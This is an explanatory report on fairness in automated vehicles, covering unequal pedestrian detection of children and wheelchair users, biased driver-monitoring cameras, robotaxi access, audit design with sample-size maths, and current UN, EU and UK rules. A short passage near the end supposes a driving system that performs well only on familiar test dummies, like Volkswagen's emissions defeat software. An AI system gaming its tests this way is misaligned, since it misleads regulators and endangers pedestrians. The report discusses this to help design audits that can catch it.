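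These calculations include only the people the software detects. If it misses a child, the planner treats the risk to that child as zero, so even fair weights would produce an unfair path. The severity of injuries also depends partly on age, but the German commission's rule against weighing personal features may prevent a planner from giving pedestrians extra room because they are frail.

### Cameras that watch the driver

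A car's sensors can also work less well for some of the people inside it than for others. Driver-monitoring cameras analyse faces and eyes, and other face-analysis software has worked better for some groups than for others. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that commercial programs for classifying gender were much less accurate on women with darker skin. Recognising a closed eyelid is a different task, so the finding doesn't show that monitoring cameras have the same problem, but it is a reason to test them by group.

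A test would have to count both missed drowsiness and false alarms. If the camera misses drowsiness more often in some drivers, those drivers and everyone around them lose protection. If it raises false alarms more often for some drivers, they get needless warnings or, if the device can stop the car from starting, lose their trip. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000 trips for most people and 5 in 1,000 for people with a certain eye shape. Someone in that group who makes 1,000 trips a year could expect five false alarms instead of one, while the average for all drivers might hardly change.

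The camera can also affect a driver's power to override the car. In the earlier example of a steering threshold that depends on attention, the car ignored 16% of deliberate pushes from drivers it did not recognise as watching the road, and about 2% from the rest. If the camera often misreads a driver's gaze, that driver would often have to push harder even while watching the road. When a manufacturer justifies its threshold under UN Regulation No. 157, the approval authority could ask for the share of ignored overrides in each group.

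### Who can use the service

Human drivers already turn some passengers away. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that, as of 2023, about half of wheelchair users' requests to ride-hailing apps went unanswered. It quotes a rider who had three drivers see them, cancel and leave. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse a passenger, but also nobody to unfold a ramp or secure a wheelchair.

A company's usual statistics, such as average waiting time, can hide unequal service. Suppose wheelchair users and other passengers each make 100 requests. The company fulfills 50 of the wheelchair users' requests and 95 of the others', and everyone it picks up waits eight minutes. The average waiting times are identical because they leave out the people who never got a ride. A fair comparison has to include every request, or better still everyone living in the area, since people who are refused often enough stop requesting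 rides.

The wheelchair-classification study from 2026 aims to have a vehicle recognise the type of wheelchair from camera images early in boarding, so that it can anticipate the weight and floor space needed, start the right boarding checklist or ask a person to confirm. Errors would make access unequal, for instance if the software mistook a heavy powered wheelchair for a light folding one and the company sent a vehicle without a suitable ramp. The researchers also tested letting the software defer when unsure, which seems wise as long as somebody is available to answer.

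A robotaxi can arrive and still be unusable if the passenger cannot reach the door. If it stops beside a high kerb, for example, it may record a successful arrival and a passenger who failed to appear. *Understanding needs and challenges with regard to pick-up and drop-off zones* (Weidig, Kanat and colleagues, 2025) used real street scenarios to study what people with mobility disabilities need at pick-up and drop-off, including how they identify the vehicle and get in. Price can also exclude people. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Navigating Toward AI* (2026) surveyed US adults with and without disabilities, and asked those who had ridden in an automated vehicle whether the ride was accessible and affordable. Companies could ask the same questions of people who tried to book a ride and gave up.

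## Independent audits of fairness

A fairness audit is a check, by someone other than the developer, of whether risks or benefits differ between groups of people. The studies that found pedestrian detectors missing children more often than adults tested open research software. Finding out whether a particular robotaxi has the same problem requires access to its software or to the vehicle itself, and the company that controls this access has a stake in the result. A company that runs its own tests can choose the streets, the confidence threshold and the results it publishes.

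### What makes an auditor independent

An outside firm may not be independent of the company that hires it. Cruise hired both Exponent and Quinn Emanuel to investigate its 2023 collision, and their findings embarrassed the company, so a paid auditor can be honest. But an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, and a company that commissions its own audits can choose not to have one.

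Type approval has a milder version of this problem. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer can apply wherever it expects the easiest treatment. The UN's cybersecurity rules partly address this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an authority must share its information at least 14 days before granting a first approval, and other authorities then have 14 days to comment. A fairness audit could use the same procedure. The audit would be even more independent if a regulator picked the auditor and paid them from a levy on all manufacturers.

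The auditor's access determines what the audit can find. Documents can show that a company has a procedure for testing whether its vehicles detect children, but not how well the vehicles do so. Logs show more about what the vehicle did, but they may have no entry for a pedestrian the software never detected, so the auditor also needs the raw sensor recordings. An auditor with access to the detection model can test it on new images. Testing the whole vehicle on a track can also show whether lidar or radar makes up for the camera's misses.

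Someone outside the company has to see the test results. A city deciding whether to allow a service at night needs the miss rates, the number of people tested and the conditions, but not the source code. Failing the test must also have a consequence, such as a lower speed limit or daytime-only operation until the vehicle passes a retest.

The US system has no independent check before vehicles go on the road, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In comments to NHTSA on the UN's draft rules, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment, and asked for evaluation by the agency or by independent experts. In its survey of 2,130 US adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver. An agency that ran such a test could report the results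 separately for different groups of people at little extra cost.

### Auditing a pedestrian detector

Suppose a regulator hires an auditor to examine a robotaxi that will drive at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night. The auditor first fixes the scope, which includes the software version, the sensors, the confidence threshold used on the road and the definition of a miss. A pedestrian counts as missed if the system is not tracking them by the time they are 25 metres away. In the earlier braking example, a car needed about 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so this definition leaves a small margin.

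Next, the auditor chooses which groups to compare and records the choice before seeing any results. Comparing five pairs of groups in four kinds of weather and light gives 20 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, a perfectly fair detector has a 64% chance of failing at least one. An auditor who chose the comparisons after seeing the results could make almost any detector look unfair, and a company could make an unfair detector look fair.

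People then label the recordings without seeing what the detector found. Two people can label independently while a third settles disagreements, as in Li and colleagues' study. Labelling mistakes usually make the detector look fairer than it is. Suppose there are equal numbers of adults and children, the detector misses 10% of adults and 20% of children, and the labellers put one in ten of each group in the other group. The measured miss rates will be 11% and 19%, so a gap of ten percentage points shrinks to eight.

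Auditors should test each group under the same conditions. Comparing children photographed at dusk with adults photographed at noon would be unfair. But auditors should match people by their distance from the car, not by their size in the image, because small size is one reason detectors miss children.

The vehicle passes if it meets two limits, one on the gap in miss rates between groups and one on the miss rate of the worst-served group. The regulator should set both limits because they depend on how much unequal risk the public will accept, and an auditor has no special authority to decide that.

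After a software update, the auditor can replay the same recordings through the new version and identify people whom only one version detected. Suppose the recordings include 3,800 children, and the update misses 60 whom the old version detected but detects 30 whom the old version missed. The miss rate rises by 0.8 points, which would be hard to distinguish from chance if the two versions had been tested on different children. Because both were tested on the same children, a split of 60 to 30 is very unlikely to be chance. The auditor has to keep the recordings secret and replace some of them regularly, or developers could train the software to pass.

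### How many pedestrians an audit needs

Small audits miss real differences. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). For miss rates of 10% and 12%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group.

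| Miss rates compared | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

If the true rates are 10% and 12%, an audit with only 200 people in each group has about a 90% chance of finding no significant difference. A company could present that as proof of fairness. The regulator should therefore make the company show that the gap is below the limit, even allowing for the margin of error, instead of making the auditor prove that it is above. The company would then have a reason to pay for a larger test.

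Rare groups are the hardest to test. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, an auditor would need recordings of 1.9 million pedestrians to find 3,800 wheelchair users. If only a tenth of the recordings were made at night, a separate night-time test would need recordings of 19 million pedestrians. With a very large comparison group, the auditor would still need about 2,100 wheelchair users, because almost all the uncertainty would then come from the smaller group.

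Using several images of each person reduces the number of people an auditor must recruit by less than it might seem. If every person appears in ten images and the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs 5.5 times as many images as if each showed a different person. Each group would then require about 20,900 images of 2,090 people, so filming 40 volunteers repeatedly would not be enough.

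Track tests with dummies need far fewer trials, because they measure distance instead of counting detections and misses. Suppose the distance at which a vehicle starts tracking a dummy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 metres. About 44 runs with a standing dummy and 44 with one in a wheelchair would have an 80% chance of revealing a difference of 3 metres. The auditor would still want recordings from real streets.

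Night-time results need a separate comparison, even when the budget is limited. Suppose a detector misses 10% of both adults and children by day, but 20% of adults and 30% of children at night. If a tenth of the recordings are made at night, the combined miss rates are 11% for adults and 12% for children, and detecting that difference would take about 16,000 people per group. Detecting the night-time difference alone would take only about 290 per group.

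### Auditing images with imperfect labels

An auditor can also check whether some groups hardly appear in the images that a company used to train its detector. Nobody can label millions of images by hand, so software has to estimate each person's age, gender or skin tone, and it makes mistakes. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) proposes a method that accounts for these mistakes.

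Three people label a sample of the images by hand. The researchers train a neural network on the sample, use it to label the rest, and measure its error rate. They then randomly replace a share of the network's labels equal to that error rate with labels drawn from the expected proportions, and compare the dataset with those proportions using three statistical tests. They repeat this many times and take the median result of each test. They report an imbalance if at least two of the three tests show one.

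The correction makes it easier for a company's dataset to pass, and the less accurate the labels are, the more it helps. Suppose 20% of the people in a set of images should have dark skin, the network labels only 10 of 100 people that way, and the network is right 76% of the time. Replacing 24% of the labels raises the share to about 12.4%. The original 10% would have been a statistically significant shortfall, but the shortfall at 12.4% is just small enough to be due to chance. If the network were right only half the time, the share would rise to 15%.

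Lafargue and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial faces and 1,500 photographs of celebrities. Their network correctly identified the skin type of 76% of the artificial faces but never more than 65% of the celebrities. When they compared the datasets with expected proportions, the corrected procedure found no imbalance in 20 of 135 cases, compared with 6 without the correction. When they compared images of men and women, the correction changed 88 of 126 results, and 84 of those changes made the audit more lenient. The researchers accept this leniency because they don't want false accusations to discourage companies from using the tool. That is reasonable for a company checking its own data, but a regulator would also need to know how often the method misses a real imbalance.

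The tests covered only faces. Labels would probably be much less accurate for pedestrians at night, who may be a few dozen pixels tall with their backs to the camera. A balanced dataset also doesn't guarantee equal detection, because a detector trained on as many children as adults may still miss the children because they are small.

### What authorities check today

UN News reports that UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system that covers an automated driving system's whole life. The safety management system consists of the company's policies, roles, training and procedures for handling risk. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the approval authority, or a technical service it designates, checks for things such as evidence of commitment to safety. One proposed edit would change "effective communication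 channels" so that the guidance refers only to the existence of channels. An inspector could then confirm that staff have somewhere to report a problem without finding out whether anyone acts on the reports.

Authorities also assess the safety case and can run confirmatory tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). None of the published summaries mentions a duty to report results by age, skin tone or disability. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists six categories of provisions in the draft of the parallel global regulation, from driving performance to monitoring after deployment, and fairness between groups is not among them.

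An authority could ask for such results under the general standard, since a vehicle that regularly failed to detect children would hardly match a competent and careful driver. But the guidance proposals leave manufacturers to explain how they apply that standard, and a manufacturer could choose to compare only overall averages. Adding a fairness requirement might not be enough without a way to assess compliance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in autumn 2026 that some of the regulation's existing requirements have no matching provision for assessing them.

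Model updates could weaken the check further. The same records include a Dutch proposal for an "AI management system", which would regulate how companies develop their models so that each update would not need new approval. This would save much work, but an update can widen a detection gap without breaking any company procedure. Testing each update on stored recordings would add little work.

EU type approval is similar. The recitals of the European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles describe assessments of the safety management system, the manufacturer's safety concept and its validation results, along with reports from vehicles in use, but do not mention a breakdown by group.

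According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN vehicle forum's group on "Equitable Occupant Protection" is cataloguing body measurements and looking for gaps in the crash-test rules, with a final report due in December 2027. Detecting pedestrians is a different problem from protecting people inside cars, but the group's work shows that regulators are willing to look beyond the average person. Driver monitoring may get less scrutiny. CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, supports testing drowsiness cameras on people with glasses and facial hair but sees no need to measure specificity, the share of alert drivers whom the system correctly leaves alone. Without that figure, nobody can check whether some drivers get more false alarms.

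Outside reviews of robotaxi operators have focused on overall safety. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation, cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's system. The study, which used data that Waymo supplied, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

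These large improvements probably benefit every group, but they don't show that each group benefits equally. If human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians, ten of them children, a 92% reduction would leave eight injured. If all eight were children, injuries to children would have fallen by only 20%. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and Waymo could rule it out by publishing the ages of those injured.

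### The AI Act, IEEE 7003 and British law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. This duty does not apply directly to vehicles that go through EU type approval. Instead, the Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. EU vehicle law will therefore require carmakers to check their data for bias only if the Commission includes that duty in the new rules.

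Developers who follow IEEE 7003, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias from the engineers' association IEEE, identify the people a system affects, check how well the data represent them, record their decisions in a "bias profile" and watch for changes after release. The standard sets no maximum gap between groups in pedestrian detection, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different miss rates for children.

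In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. Neither aim mentions particular groups. The act also requires the government to assess every year whether the fleet's performance is consistent with the principles, so if ministers added equal protection for different groups to the principles, the assessment would have to cover it.

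A joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission lists both a safety case and an equality impact assessment as parts of authorisation. The government has yet to consult on the details of the authorisation process, which would be a natural place to require miss rates by group. The act already directs authorities to consider what they would learn about serving older and disabled passengers by granting a passenger service permit. This provision concerns access to the vehicle, not the safety of a wheelchair user crossing in front of it.

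### The AI4People proposals

Lütge and colleagues come closest to proposing a fairness audit. They want companies to test their systems for unfair differences by skin tone, gender, age and other characteristics, and to train them on varied data from the places where they will operate. Companies would keep records of their training data and supplement their internal audits with regular audits by independent test centres. After a fatal crash, a designated organisation in each country could examine the vehicle's code and data.

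The committee suggests that governments consider "ethics standards boards" to assess whether the systems work fairly, and that they consider requiring carmakers to explain how they avoid bias before they may sell a vehicle. It cites laws that require independent bias tests of facial recognition software as a possible model. It doesn't specify who would sit on the boards, how large a gap they should tolerate or whether they could stop a sale. A board could sensibly recommend the limits after hearing from groups such as wheelchair users, while a test centre takes the measurements and a regulator enforces the limits. Philosophers and disability advocates can discuss how much unequal risk is acceptable, but they would need engineers to tell them whether a lidar test was sound.

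### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming the test

Companies have good reasons to protect their software, and Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its technical explanation of the Cybercab confidential. But a fairness audit can mostly work without source code. NIST, the US standards agency, tests face-recognition programs that developers submit in compiled form and publishes their error rates for different groups. A vehicle regulator could similarly run companies' compiled software on recorded sensor data and publish the miss rates for each group.

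Newer designs are harder to audit. In an "end-to-end" system, a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to driving decisions, so there may be no separate list of detected pedestrians from which to calculate a miss rate. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has raised concerns at the UN about how little outsiders can learn about the decisions of such systems. An auditor can still measure where the vehicle begins to slow down for a child and for an adult, which is closer to what matters to pedestrians.

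Privacy is a stronger objection, because a test by skin tone or disability requires someone to record these characteristics, and pedestrians in street recordings haven't agreed to that. Lütge and colleagues want special protection for biometric data about people outside the vehicle. For rare groups, the auditor could pay volunteers who consent. Volunteers are also the only way to include people whose disabilities aren't visible in recordings. For ordinary recordings, labellers could work in a secure facility and release only totals, leaving out any so small that they might identify a person. Blurring faces would also protect people, but it could change how well the detector works.

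A vehicle could also pass the test without being safer. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and a driving system could similarly perform well only with familiar dummies. Secret recordings, surprise tests and data from normal service would make this harder. The European Commission has presented research to the UN on indicators such as near misses. Comparing near misses by age would help show whether a vehicle that does well in the test also does well on the street.

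Audits also take time, and more people could die during a long delay if the vehicles are safer than human drivers for everyone. A regulator doesn't have to test every group before allowing a service to start. It could begin with children and adults, by day and by night, because the evidence of a gap is strongest there and children are common enough to test. Track tests with wheelchair dummies could run at the same time, and larger studies of rarer groups could follow while the fleet is still small.
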